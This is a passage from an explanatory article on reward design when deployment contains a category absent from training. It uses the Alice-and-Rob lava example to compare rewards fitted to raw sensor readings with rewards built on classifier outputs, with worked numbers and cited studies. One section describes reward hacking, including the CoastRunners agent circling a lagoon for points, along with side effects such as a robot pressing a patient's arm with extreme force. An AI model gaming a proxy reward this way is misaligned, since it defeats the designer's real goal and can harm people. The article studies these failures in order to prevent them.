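# Reward design when deployment contains a category that training did not: raw observations and classifier outputs compared

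## A reward function meets a category it was not written for

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a robot, or a program that acts) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number produced by a rule called the reward function, which the designer uses to specify what the agent should do. She writes this function, or trains it from data, with certain situations in mind, but the agent then also works in others. Some of those contain kinds of things she never considered. The agent will still give such a thing a value, and that value depends a good deal on how she built the reward function.

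*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an engineer, Alice, who wants her robot, Rob, to drive to a target location. She expects lawns and dirt paths on the way, so she trains a classifier, a program that sorts sensor input into categories, to tell grass, dirt and target apart. She then writes a reward function that uses the classifier's output and favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Rob behaves well in her tests, but in deployment Rob comes to a stretch of lava. The classifier has no category for lava and returns a meaningless answer, the reward function turns that answer into an arbitrary number, and Rob may drive straight in. Nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, since the classifier did return a category and the reward function did its arithmetic correctly.

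### States, policies and weighted sums

The usual mathematical description of a task like Rob's is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts: a set of states (Rob's possible positions on the map), a set of actions (a move north, south, east or west), a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a horizon (the number of steps the agent has). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state at each time step. Following a policy produces a trajectory, written ξ, which for Rob is a route across the map. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards.

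To compute the reward of a trajectory, the designer first describes the trajectory by a list of numbers, its feature vector φ(ξ). Rob's features might be the number of cells of each terrain on the route. A linear reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

r(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Suppose Alice sets a reward of +10 for reaching the target, −1 for each cell of dirt (so that shorter routes score higher) and −3 for each cell of grass. A route over five cells of dirt scores 10 − 5 = 5. A shortcut over two cells of grass scores 10 − 6 = 4, so Rob takes the dirt path, as Alice intended.

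Reward functions are still commonly written as weighted sums of features. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, choose this form because people can read it and because it keeps the computation manageable. They use the features to capture anything nonlinear in what the designer wants. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods in which language models write reward functions as code, reports that most of the resulting functions are also weighted sums. With a weighted sum, a kind of terrain can affect Rob's reward only through the feature values in φ, so if those values are meaningless for lava, the reward is too.

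### The reward design problem

Alice's weights are a proxy reward, the function she wrote and gave to Rob. Her true reward is the function that captures what she wants, including in situations she did not foresee. It heavily penalizes lava, although she never thought of lava.

A reward function can differ from the designer's true goal without being a mistake. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treat the choice of a reward function as a problem in its own right. They consider an agent, the reward functions it could have, the environments it might live in, and a fitness function that scores its whole history. The best reward function is the one that leads the agent to the highest expected fitness, and it need not resemble the fitness function at all. In one of their simulations, a creature on a small grid gained a unit of fitness for every step on which it was not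 hungry. Water carried no fitness, but the creature could not eat while thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they searched, every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. Such a proxy differs from the true goal in a way that helps a limited learner, and it is misspecified only if the difference leads to behaviour the designer does not want.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adopt this framework but place the limitation in the designer, who can make mistakes, rather than in the agent. Their reward design problem consists of a true reward, a set of proxies the designer can choose from, a model of how the agent will behave under each proxy, and a world model, which is an MDP without its reward function, in which she believes the agent will work. She succeeds if her proxy leads the agent to high true reward *in that world model*. Alice meets this standard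 because Rob finds sensible routes on every map of grass and dirt, and the criterion covers no other maps. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from nearly the same setup, in which an agent optimises only an approximation of the designer's reward function.

In practice, designers propose a reward, train a policy on it, watch what happens, revise the reward and repeat. Shi and Knox note that even experts proceed largely by trial and error, and language models now often propose and revise the rewards. Many errors survive this process. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A designer who thinks to measure the force can find that error because it occurs in the training environment.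 But if none of Alice's maps contains lava, she can repeat the process a hundred times without learning anything about lava.

### How deployment can differ from training

Distribution shift means any difference between the situations in training and those at deployment. The term is too broad to be much use by itself. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers call a method robust to "distributional shift" after testing it against only one or two changes. In the paper's own comparison, no method did best under all the changes examined. For Alice, four kinds of change are worth distinguishing.

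The known categories may appear in new proportions while each looks the same as before, which statisticians call label shift. This happens when Rob moves from a district of dirt tracks to one that is mostly lawn. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example, in which a pneumonia classifier trained while the disease was rare loses accuracy when the disease becomes common.

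The known categories may instead look different in deployment. For example, Rob's camera recorded grass by day in training and now records it at night. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the day-and-night case to explain covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. The resulting errors are often made with high confidence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes speech recognisers trained on clean recordings that did very badly on noisy speech but still reported high confidence in their wrong answers.

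The dynamics may also change. If Rob's tyres lose their grip, the same command from the same position leads somewhere else, and Rob now slides onto the lawn under a policy that used to keep it on the path.

Lava is a different case because it is a new category. Liu and colleagues call this open-set label shift, in which some category has probability zero in training but not at deployment, and the categories that were in training look the same as before. Their example is a classifier trained on cats and dogs that has to label a monkey as one or the other. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) gives the example of a face recognition system that is trained on authorised staff and then encounters visitors and intruders at the door. The paper also allows the proportions of the known categories to change at the same time. Real deployments will often combine new categories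 with changed proportions.

The term "semantic shift" does not have a settled meaning. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses it only for new categories, such as bicycles when training included none, and treats it as independent of changes in appearance. Hodge and colleagues use it for new categories when they discuss classifiers, but for altered dynamics, such as those caused by worn tyres, when they discuss reinforcement learning. They also explain that categories go missing from training data because examples are too expensive to collect, too dangerous to collect, or very rare. All three reasons apply to lava. This suggests that the categories a robot has never seen are not a random sample of those in the world, since some are missing because they are dangerous.

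### What the written reward leaves open

When the lawns get bigger, the light fails or the tyres wear down, the weight of −3 that Alice gave grass still reflects what she wants. An engineer could improve Rob's perception or control without asking her anything. Better perception would not be enough for lava. Even if Rob had a perfect lava detector, and so a fourth feature that counts lava cells, that feature would need a weight, and Alice never chose one.

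Nobody can recover the weight by watching Rob in training either. Every route on every training map has a lava count of zero, so the lava term contributes w × 0 = 0 to the total whatever w is. Weights of −1,000 and +1,000 on lava therefore lead to the same behaviour there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base their approach on this observation. If two reward functions would have produced similar behaviour where the designer was testing, the fact that she wrote down one of them is no evidence against the other.

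Alice's tests can leave the weight of a known category uncertain too. On the small map above, with its five cells of dirt and two of grass, any grass weight below −2.5 sends Rob along the path, so −3 and −30 produce the same route. On a map where avoiding the same two cells of grass means a detour of twelve cells of dirt, Rob cuts across the lawn at −3 but goes round it at −30. New proportions can therefore expose a trade-off that Alice never checked. But she did think about grass, and her tests fix at least the sign of its weight and a bound on it, whereas they fix neither for lava.

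### Side effects and reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues name two ways a wrong or missing value can do harm. The first, a negative side effect, is harm in some respect that the proxy reward leaves out. In their example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over vases, but she cannot list every possible obstacle. Lava poses the same problem. If three cells of lava lie on the straight line to the target and the lava weight is zero, the direct route earns 10 and the dirt path earns 5. A literal agent, meaning one that maximises the proxy exactly as written, drives through the lava.

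Reward hacking means obtaining high proxy reward in a way that fails the true reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Human players understand the goal as finishing the race, preferably ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained an agent to maximise its score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

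*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates hacks that exploit a flawed reward from hacks that exploit a loosely built environment, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. The boat exploited a flawed reward, since it kept to the scoring rules. This hack didn't require an unseen category, because the targets were in the game from the start. The correlation between points and progress holds on an ordinary run but fails in the lagoon. An unseen category can break a correlation in the same way. If lava happens to resemble the target in whatever quantities the reward function measures, Rob will seek the lava out rather than merely fail to avoid it.

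### Two ways to build the reward

Alice can turn her wishes into a reward function in at least two ways. She can collect sensor readings from samples of grass, dirt and target, assign each sample the value she wants, and fit a function that predicts the value directly from the readings. In this raw-observation reward, the features in φ are the readings. Or, as in the story, she can train a classifier on the same samples and put her weights on its output. In this classifier-based reward, the features are the categories. If the classifier must place every input in one of a fixed list of categories (a closed-set classifier), the reward function receives lava only as grass, dirt or target.

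Both constructions produce a number for lava, and neither number reflects anything Alice wanted. They may still differ in how harmful that number tends to be and in whether the agent has any way to tell that it has no basis. Amodei and colleagues want any model outside its training distribution to perform well often and to recognize when it is performing badly. A model may do only one of these. A badly wrong value does little damage if Rob can detect that it is unreliable and stop or ask Alice, but a value that is only slightly too high is enough to send Rob into the lava if nothing marks it as a guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who have the agent treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, tried both constructions in a simulated version of Alice's problem and found the classifier-based reward much harder for every method they tested. That result is awkward for common engineering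 practice, because a reward defined on named categories is easier for a person to read and check.

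## Reward fitted to raw observations

To build a raw-observation reward, Alice fits a function directly to her labelled sensor readings, and Rob applies it to every new reading in deployment. The names "grass" and "dirt" matter only while Alice is labelling samples, because the finished function contains only weights on sensor channels.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues fitted one of their proxy rewards to raw observations. Each cell of their simulated map produced a reading of 50 numbers that varied randomly around an average for its terrain. They collected 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target, assigned +1 to target, +0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass, and ran a linear regression, which finds the weights with the smallest total squared error. A version with four numbers per reading is small enough to work out by hand.

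### Four channels and one free weight

Suppose target, dirt and grass each activate one channel, and the fourth channel is zero for all three. Alice uses the same three rewards, which here replace the ones from her earlier map.

| Terrain | Reading | Reward Alice assigns | Reward the fit returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 0, 0, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Dirt | (0, 1, 0, 0) | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Grass | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
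| Lava | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 1) | none | 0.61 + k |

The target samples fix the first weight at 1, the dirt samples fix the second at 0.1 and the grass samples fix the third at −0.2. As with the weight on lava cells earlier, every sample multiplies the fourth weight by zero, so any value k fits equally well. Regression software commonly returns the solution with the smallest norm (the smallest sum of squared weights), which is w = (1, 0.1, −0.2, 0). Gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, gives the same answer if it starts from zero, because each step adds multiples of the training readings, which are all zero in channel four.

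For lava, the sum is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.2) + 1 × k = 0.61 + k. The smallest-norm weights give k = 0, so the reward for lava is 0.61, about six times the reward for dirt, and Rob will prefer lava to everything except the target. Rob would rank lava below grass if k were less than −0.81, and above the target if k were greater than 0.39. Alice's data fit all of these values of k equally well. Testing on held-out samples will not help her choose between them, since those samples come from the same three terrains.

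*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general problem. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper gives examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics in which such predictors behaved very differently in deployment.

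When the reward is linear, the training data determine the reward for a new reading if and only if that reading is a weighted sum of training readings, however many channels there are. The lava reading is 0.6 of a target reading, 0.3 of a dirt reading and 0.1 of a grass reading, plus one unit of channel four. The first three terms add up to a reward of 0.61 under every set of weights that fits the data, so all the uncertainty is in the channel four term. A closed-set classifier would reduce the same reading to one of three names, and the reward function would never receive channel four.

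Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, built a theory of learning on this test. Their algorithms must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know", and they may answer "I don't know" only a limited number of times. In the opening example, an agent chooses among three paths. The cost of each step is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. After one trip along the middle path, it has seen that a step with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. It can subtract to find that (0, 1, 1) costs 2, but it can't deduce the cost of (0, 0, 1). An agent that just fits weights to the data may settle on weights of (1, 1, 1), which match what it has seen. It then estimates the costs of the top, middle and bottom paths at 14, 13 and 14, and always takes the middle one, although the top path's true cost is 12.

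Li and colleagues have the agent assume that an unknown step carries no penalty, so that it tries the step and learns the result. That works well when a bad trip does little harm. Rob could not recover from a trip into lava, so he still needs to recognize that the step is unknown but should respond differently, for example by planning for the lower plausible values of k or by asking Alice.

### How noise hides the missing information

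Real sensors rarely read exactly zero. Suppose that channel four varies randomly on all the known terrains, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that Alice's labels vary randomly around the intended rewards, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The regression can now estimate k from how the labels change with channel four. Since the labels don't depend on channel four, the estimate is about zero.

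The standard error measures how much this estimate would vary from one set of samples to another. It is roughly the scatter of the labels divided by the product of the noise in the channel and the square root of the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, that is 0.05 / (0.1 × 31.6), or about 0.016. The 95 per cent interval for the reward of lava then runs from about 0.58 to 0.64. An engineer who looked only at this interval would conclude that Rob's estimate is accurate.

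The confidence is unjustified. The data show that small fluctuations in channel four on grass, dirt and target are unrelated to reward, but they provide no information about a reading of 1, which is ten standard deviations out and has a different physical cause. The interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the same linear relation holds everywhere. A less noisy sensor would have given more warning by producing a wider interval. If the noise were a hundred times weaker, the standard error would be about 1.6 and the interval would run from roughly −2.5 to 3.7.

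The readings still contain some evidence of the problem. The lava reading has about 25 times the average leverage, a statistical measure of how far an input lies from the training inputs relative to their spread. The noisy version of the algorithm in Li and colleagues uses a similar check and gives no answer if it has too few samples near the new input, or if the samples it has are poorly suited to estimating the weights there. But its guarantee also assumes that the function it is learning is linear in the inputs, and with enough samples it would assign high confidence to k as well.

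That assumption is probably false for lava. If Alice's true reward for lava is −10, a linear function needs a weight of k = −10.61 on channel four to produce it. An ordinary flicker of 0.1 in that channel would then change the reward of a dirt cell by about 1, enough to make dirt look like the target. No single weight can penalise lava and also leave the reward for dirt unaffected by flicker.

### What a linear reward cannot represent

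Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit for colours. They write that if Rob's readings were red, green and blue values, the set of linear rewards would be unlikely to contain a good approximation to the true one. For example, yellow on a screen is red plus green. Suppose the target is pure yellow, (1, 1, 0), with a reward of 1, and grass is pure green, (0, 1, 0), with a reward of −0.2. Red is yellow minus green, so any weighted sum of the colour values that fits both must give pure red a reward of 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2, which makes the reward for red lava higher than the reward for the target. The yellow and green samples fully determine the red and green weights, so there is no free weight to warn of the error, and more samples of those colours would only confirm the same answer.

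A nonlinear function, in practice a neural network, can represent a reward that is high for yellow and very low for red, but nothing in Alice's data makes the network learn that reward. Its output on unfamiliar input depends on its architecture and training. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the output of a two-layer ReLU network quickly becomes a straight line as the input moves away from the training range. As the reading in some channel gets stronger, the reward will therefore typically keep rising or keep falling. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a network of GELU units, which are smoother, and found that its output diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

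Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different tendency for inputs with many dimensions, such as images and text. Across eight datasets, the more the inputs differed from the training data, the closer the predictions came to a constant. That constant was close to the best prediction possible without using the input. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, so that the network's built-in constants dominate the output. The two findings need not conflict, because the straight-line result concerns moving further out in one direction, while Kang and colleagues mostly tested inputs that were corrupted, redrawn or altered in other ways. They also found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

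For a reward fitted by squared error, the best blind guess is the average of the training rewards. If Alice collects equal numbers of target, dirt and grass samples, that average is (1 + 0.1 − 0.2) / 3 = 0.3, and Rob again prefers lava to dirt. If she samples 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with hardly any target, the average is about 0.01 and Rob prefers dirt. Whether Rob enters the lava would therefore depend on how she samples. Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training rewards so that the blind guess is cautious. In their test, a classifier earned +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Guessing blindly among many labels earns a strongly negative reward on average, so a network that falls back on averages will abstain. Alice could do something similar by giving Rob an option to stop, provided that lava does push the network towards its average.

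### Learned rewards on unfamiliar states

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, showed that a learned reward can be badly wrong without the agent's behaviour revealing it. They studied rewards that a network learns from comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour, supplied by an agent that trains alongside the reward. Such rewards are usually tested by whether that agent behaves well. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch and scored the new agent by the true reward, which they had used to generate the comparisons.

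In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, increasing the first agent's total training from one million to eight million steps made that agent better but the new agent worse. This is probably because a skilled agent supplies mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

The second environment is closer to the lava case. It is a 20-by-20 grid with a wall across the middle, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner half. The first agent seldom left that half, so the reward network had little data on the outer one. New agents trained on a single network's reward performed inconsistently, and many ended with almost no true reward because the network had assigned spurious high values to cells in the outer half. The network's input had one channel per cell, which was 1 for the agent's position and 0 everywhere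 else. If the agent never occupies a cell in any clip, that cell's channel is always zero, like Alice's fourth, and the weights attached to it keep their random initial values.

Averaging five networks removed the failures in this grid, and every new agent did at least as well as the one that had supplied the clips. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so the false peaks were lower. This makes failures less likely but does not supply the missing information. McKinney and colleagues also caution that their environments were simple and that what helped there may not help at scale. The more recent reward models in *RewardUQ* (2026) output an uncertainty u alongside the reward r, which gives an upper bound r + βu and a lower bound r − βu for a chosen β. The bounds help with lava only if u grows on unfamiliar input, and the standard error in the four-channel example did not grow enough.

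Later work with robots found much the same weakness. *RoboScape-R* (2025) compared several rewards on a scene absent from training. The reward module that had learned only from the old scenes did worst and gave what the paper calls a meaningless reward, while a rule computed from the simulator's physical state still worked. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested image-based reward models after moving the objects, turning the camera or changing the objects' colour and size. The strongest of these models separated successful from failed attempts by 0.16 on average under familiar conditions, but by only 0.03 or 0.04 under each change. The paper's own method tracks how the objects move and computes the reward from that with a short program. Its gap also shrank, from 0.80 to between 0.32 and 0.46. On a real robot arm with two unfamiliar boxes, 30 minutes of training with this reward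 led to 18 successful openings out of 20 for one box and 17 out of 20 for the other, compared with none when the image-based model supplied the reward.

Those were familiar kinds of object in a new form, whereas Rob's problem is a new kind of object. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem. A reward learned from demonstrations of packing a paintbrush may assign arbitrary values to modelling clay, although both are art supplies. Matching objects by appearance pairs the paintbrush with a dish scrubber, and matching by name pairs it with a toothbrush. Their system instead uses a language model to infer the purpose of the demonstrations, then treats each new object either as equivalent to a training object or as a distraction. This predicted people's preferences better than the alternatives on all four tasks, by about 20 per cent on the two harder ones. Amin and colleagues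 note that the system cannot yet abstain when it is unsure. Lava would fit neither option, since it isn't equivalent to anything Alice demonstrated and is hardly a distraction.

Rewards fitted to raw input sometimes carry over to new conditions. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) fits rewards to images using a vision model pretrained on other images. A version trained in simulation gave a sensibly shaped reward on real hardware, though the researchers could judge this only by eye. The pretrained encoding probably explains much of this result, because it places similar scenes close together before reward training begins. More varied reward data helps only with the kind of variety it contains. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a model to tell successful from failed runs by AI agents. Adding runs from more agents improved its performance on agents it had not seen, but on unseen benchmarks it did no better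 than an encoder without that training, regardless of the size of the training pool.

### Describing the state before scoring it

*Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against simply preferring raw input. Its dataset contains 2,454 sequences of actions and observations from five text environments, which cover household chores, science experiments, online shopping, block stacking and text adventures. The task was to predict, at every step, how close the agent was to its goal. The error measure is 0 when predicted and true rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated.

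Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on the raw text of one environment at a time, using 35,000 pairs of better and worse sequences for each. The household model had an error of 0.21 on household chores and between 0.41 and 0.62 elsewhere. The shopping model had an error of 0.24 on shopping but about 0.71 on three of the other four environments, where its rewards were no better than noise. The paper reports that error rose by an average of 138 per cent on unseen tasks, but the errors it lists for each environment give an increase of about 110 to 130 per cent, depending on how they are averaged. The models' average error on unfamiliar environments was 0.60, worse than the 0.54 of a rule that ignores the text and raises the reward a little at every step.

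Their alternative, StateFactory, is not trained on rewards. A language model turns each observation and the goal into lists of objects with attributes, such as a mug whose location is the table, and the reward is the similarity between the two lists. The average error was 0.297, close to the 0.282 of a model trained on all five environments. Structuring the descriptions reduced the error considerably. Comparing raw observations with the goal gave an error of 0.57, which fell to 0.43 when only the relevant sentences were kept, 0.35 when these were grouped by object, and 0.30 when each object was split into separate attributes. The language model's general knowledge also mattered, because the same model reached an error of 0.322 when asked to score progress directly from the raw text.

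An intermediate description can carry over to new situations much better than a reward fitted to raw text. Unlike Alice's classifier, StateFactory's descriptions have no fixed list of categories, so a language model could write "lava" in the description of Rob's surroundings even if nobody had planned for it. But that wouldn't keep Rob away from the lava, because StateFactory averages the similarity only over the objects in the goal. If the goal is to reach the target, lava on the way has no effect on the reward, so Alice would have to mention it in the goal or give it a weight herself.

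## Reward computed from a classifier's output

Computing a reward from a classifier's output takes more steps than computing a fitted reward. For each cell on a route, Rob's sensors produce a reading, and the classifier turns it into one score per category. The classifier then either picks the category with the highest score or converts the scores into probabilities. The cell's value is the chosen category's reward in Alice's table (again +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass), or the average of the three rewards weighted by the probabilities. Rob adds up the cell values to get the total for the route. Alice writes the table without using the sensor readings, and her rewards aren't used to train the classifier.

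*TerrainNet* (Meng, Hatch and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of pipeline running on a passenger-sized off-road vehicle. A neural network estimates from camera images what share of each map cell is dirt, trail, grass, bush, rock and so on. The planner multiplies each share by a hand-tuned cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed, and adjusts the result for speed and the risk of rolling over. At each time step, it sums these costs along 3,000 candidate paths and steers by an average that gives more weight to paths with lower total costs.

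### Why engineers build rewards this way

Alice can see from her table that grass is worse than dirt. If a customer cares more about the lawn, she changes one number, whereas with a fitted reward she would have to relabel her samples and run the regression again. She can also add a row for a new category. The TerrainNet training data contained no snow, but deep snow covered the site at the time of a field test. The engineers labelled 15 laser scans containing snow, added snow and snow-covered trail to the categories, and trained the network a little further. The vehicle finished a 1.1-kilometre run with two human interventions, which Meng and colleagues attribute mainly to wheel slip that disrupted its position estimates. The engineers could add these categories because they knew about the snow before the run, but Alice can't add a row for lava because she doesn't know about it.

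A perception system takes a lot of work to build, and a reward defined on named categories can reuse an existing one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a more elaborate version of Alice's table in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. A reward machine is a diagram of stages. Named events, such as collecting a package or running a red light, move the agent between stages and earn it rewards or penalties. A separate program has to decide which events have occurred. In one simulated driving task, the general-purpose model GPT-4o did this nearly as well as a classifier trained for the task.

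Robotics researchers have criticized the table that assigns a cost to each category. *How Does It Feel?* (2022) points out that there is no obvious way to turn human-defined categories into costs, so engineers often hard-code the costs. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023) objects that one such mapping is coarse and hard to carry over to other robots, and *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) adds that labelling by hand is laborious. These criticisms concern categories that are in the table, but a category missing from training, such as lava, has no row in it.

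### Lava in the four-channel example

Suppose Alice uses a nearest-mean classifier, which labels each reading with the terrain whose average reading is closest. The usual measure is the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences across the channels. Lava reads (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 1) and the target reads (1, 0, 0, 0), so the squared distance between them is

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 1² = 1.26.

The squared distance is 1.86 to dirt and 2.26 to grass. The classifier therefore labels the lava as target, and Rob receives +1 for driving into it.

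Channel four contributes the final 1² to this sum. Its value is zero for all three known terrains, so it adds the same amount to all three distances and cancels when the classifier compares them. If the channel read 5 instead of 1, each distance would grow by 24 and the label would stay the same.

The raw-observation reward for lava was 0.61 + k, and an agent that compared the reward functions consistent with Alice's data would find different values of k. The classifier-based reward has no k. Only one table gives the three known terrains their intended values, and it gives lava +1, so the same agent would find no alternative tables to compare. The reward function therefore no longer reflects any uncertainty about lava, although Alice knows no more about it than before.

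The distances could have revealed that the lava was unlike any known terrain. If each channel varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, a known terrain lies at an average squared distance of 0.04 from its own mean, and the lava is more than thirty times as far from the nearest mean. The classifier uses only the order of the distances, but a separate detector could check their size and reject the input.

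Choosing a single category also magnifies small differences. A lava cell that reads (0.46, 0.44, 0.1, 1) counts as target and earns +1, while its neighbour at (0.44, 0.46, 0.1, 1) counts as dirt and earns +0.1. The raw-observation reward for these two cells differs by less than 0.02, whatever k is. Sensor noise can therefore make a few cells in a field of lava earn +1, and an agent that maximises reward will tend to find them.

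A classifier's probabilities can become more certain as a reading moves further from the training data. The standard conversion from scores to probabilities, called softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. With the negative squared distances as scores, lava has a probability of 0.52 of being target, 0.29 of being dirt and 0.19 of being grass. Channel four still has no effect, because it multiplies all three exponentials by the same factor. Multiplying the whole lava reading by ten, as a much stronger signal might, moves it much further from anything in training. The squared distances become 135, 141 and 145, and the probability of target rises to 0.997.

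### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of neural networks behaves in this way. Their theorem covers classifiers built from ReLU or leaky ReLU units, with the usual kinds of layers and a linear output layer. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

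f(x) = Vx + a,

where V has one row of weights for each category. The theorem assumes that no region has two identical rows in V, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Then for almost every input x, there is some category whose softmax probability at the scaled input αx approaches 1 as α grows.

The proof follows the ray from the origin through x. Because the regions are convex, the ray cannot re-enter one it has left, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the score of category c is α(v_c·x) + a_c, where v_c is its row of V. The category with the largest v_c·x eventually leads each of the others by a margin that grows linearly with α, so its softmax probability approaches 1. The word "almost" excludes inputs for which two categories tie for the largest v_c·x.

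Alice's nearest-mean classifier is a simple case with a single region. After the shared terms cancel, each terrain's score is twice the reading in its own channel, minus 1. On lava, the score for target is 0.6 higher than for dirt and 1 higher than for grass. At ten times the signal strength, these gaps grow to 6 and 10. A reading with a signal only in channel four is one of the exceptions, because the three terrains tie at every strength and each gets a probability of one third.

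The theorem rules out some easy repairs. Engineers often soften an overconfident classifier by dividing all its scores by a constant, but the highest score's lead over the others still grows without limit as an input moves away from the training data. The classifier therefore reaches the same confidence, only at a greater distance. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the classifier gives these distant inputs high confidence.

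Rob's camera cannot return an unlimited signal, so the theorem does not strictly apply to ordinary images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested it on random noise images. The median factor by which an image had to be scaled to bring a network to 99.9 per cent confidence was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the dataset. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range of pixel values, at least 98.7 per cent of them still received a confidence above 95 per cent. In a test closer to the lava problem, a network trained to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle had an average confidence of 95 per cent on new pictures of those kinds and 80 per cent on photographs of house numbers. The drop is modest, and the network must have been as confident about many individual house numbers as about a genuine animal.

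The theorem applies less widely to newer architectures, many of which include layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded, however distant the input. Without one, the output grows without limit for some training sets. The paper's experiments with small networks agreed with the proof, and the result applies equally to a network that predicts reward directly from readings. A classifier with bounded scores can still give a category a high probability. With two categories, for example, a lead of 5 in score gives a probability of 0.993.

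### An extra class for everything else

Hein and colleagues also trained on noise images, penalizing any answer other than equal probabilities. This reduced the average confidence on house numbers from 80 to 26 per cent, but it stayed at 76 per cent on photographs of a hundred other kinds of object, which look more like the training pictures. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) puts a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of using one fixed set. It proves that, for two-category problems, the confidence far from the data then approaches a limit below 1.

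A "none of these" category is not guaranteed to get the highest score if its score is linear like the others. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) instead compute this score from the squares of the network's internal features, with weights that must be positive. As the features get larger, the squared score outgrows every linear one. The researchers proved that no original category's probability can then approach 1 far from the data. For ReLU networks, under a condition similar to the one in the earlier theorem, the added category eventually has the highest score for almost every input.

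The guarantee applies only to inputs far enough from the training data, so it does little to help Rob with lava at its ordinary strength. Suppose Alice adds an extra class whose score is the sum of the four squared channels minus 3, and keeps the linear scores for the known terrains. The extra class has a probability of about 4 per cent on ordinary terrain, 8 per cent on lava, and practically 100 per cent on lava at ten times the strength. To catch unfamiliar inputs closer to the training data, Rashid and colleagues also train the extra class on a separate collection of unfamiliar examples. Whether it catches lava then depends on how well that collection prepares it.

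Alice must also give the extra class a reward. If she chooses −10 and weights each class's reward by its probability, the 4 per cent probability assigned to the extra class on ordinary terrain lowers Rob's reward by nearly 0.4 per cell. That is more than the difference in reward between dirt and grass, so it would push Rob towards short cuts across the lawn.

### What probability weighting can and cannot express

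Without an extra class, the probability-weighted reward is

r(x) = p_target × 1 + p_dirt × 0.1 + p_grass × (−0.2).

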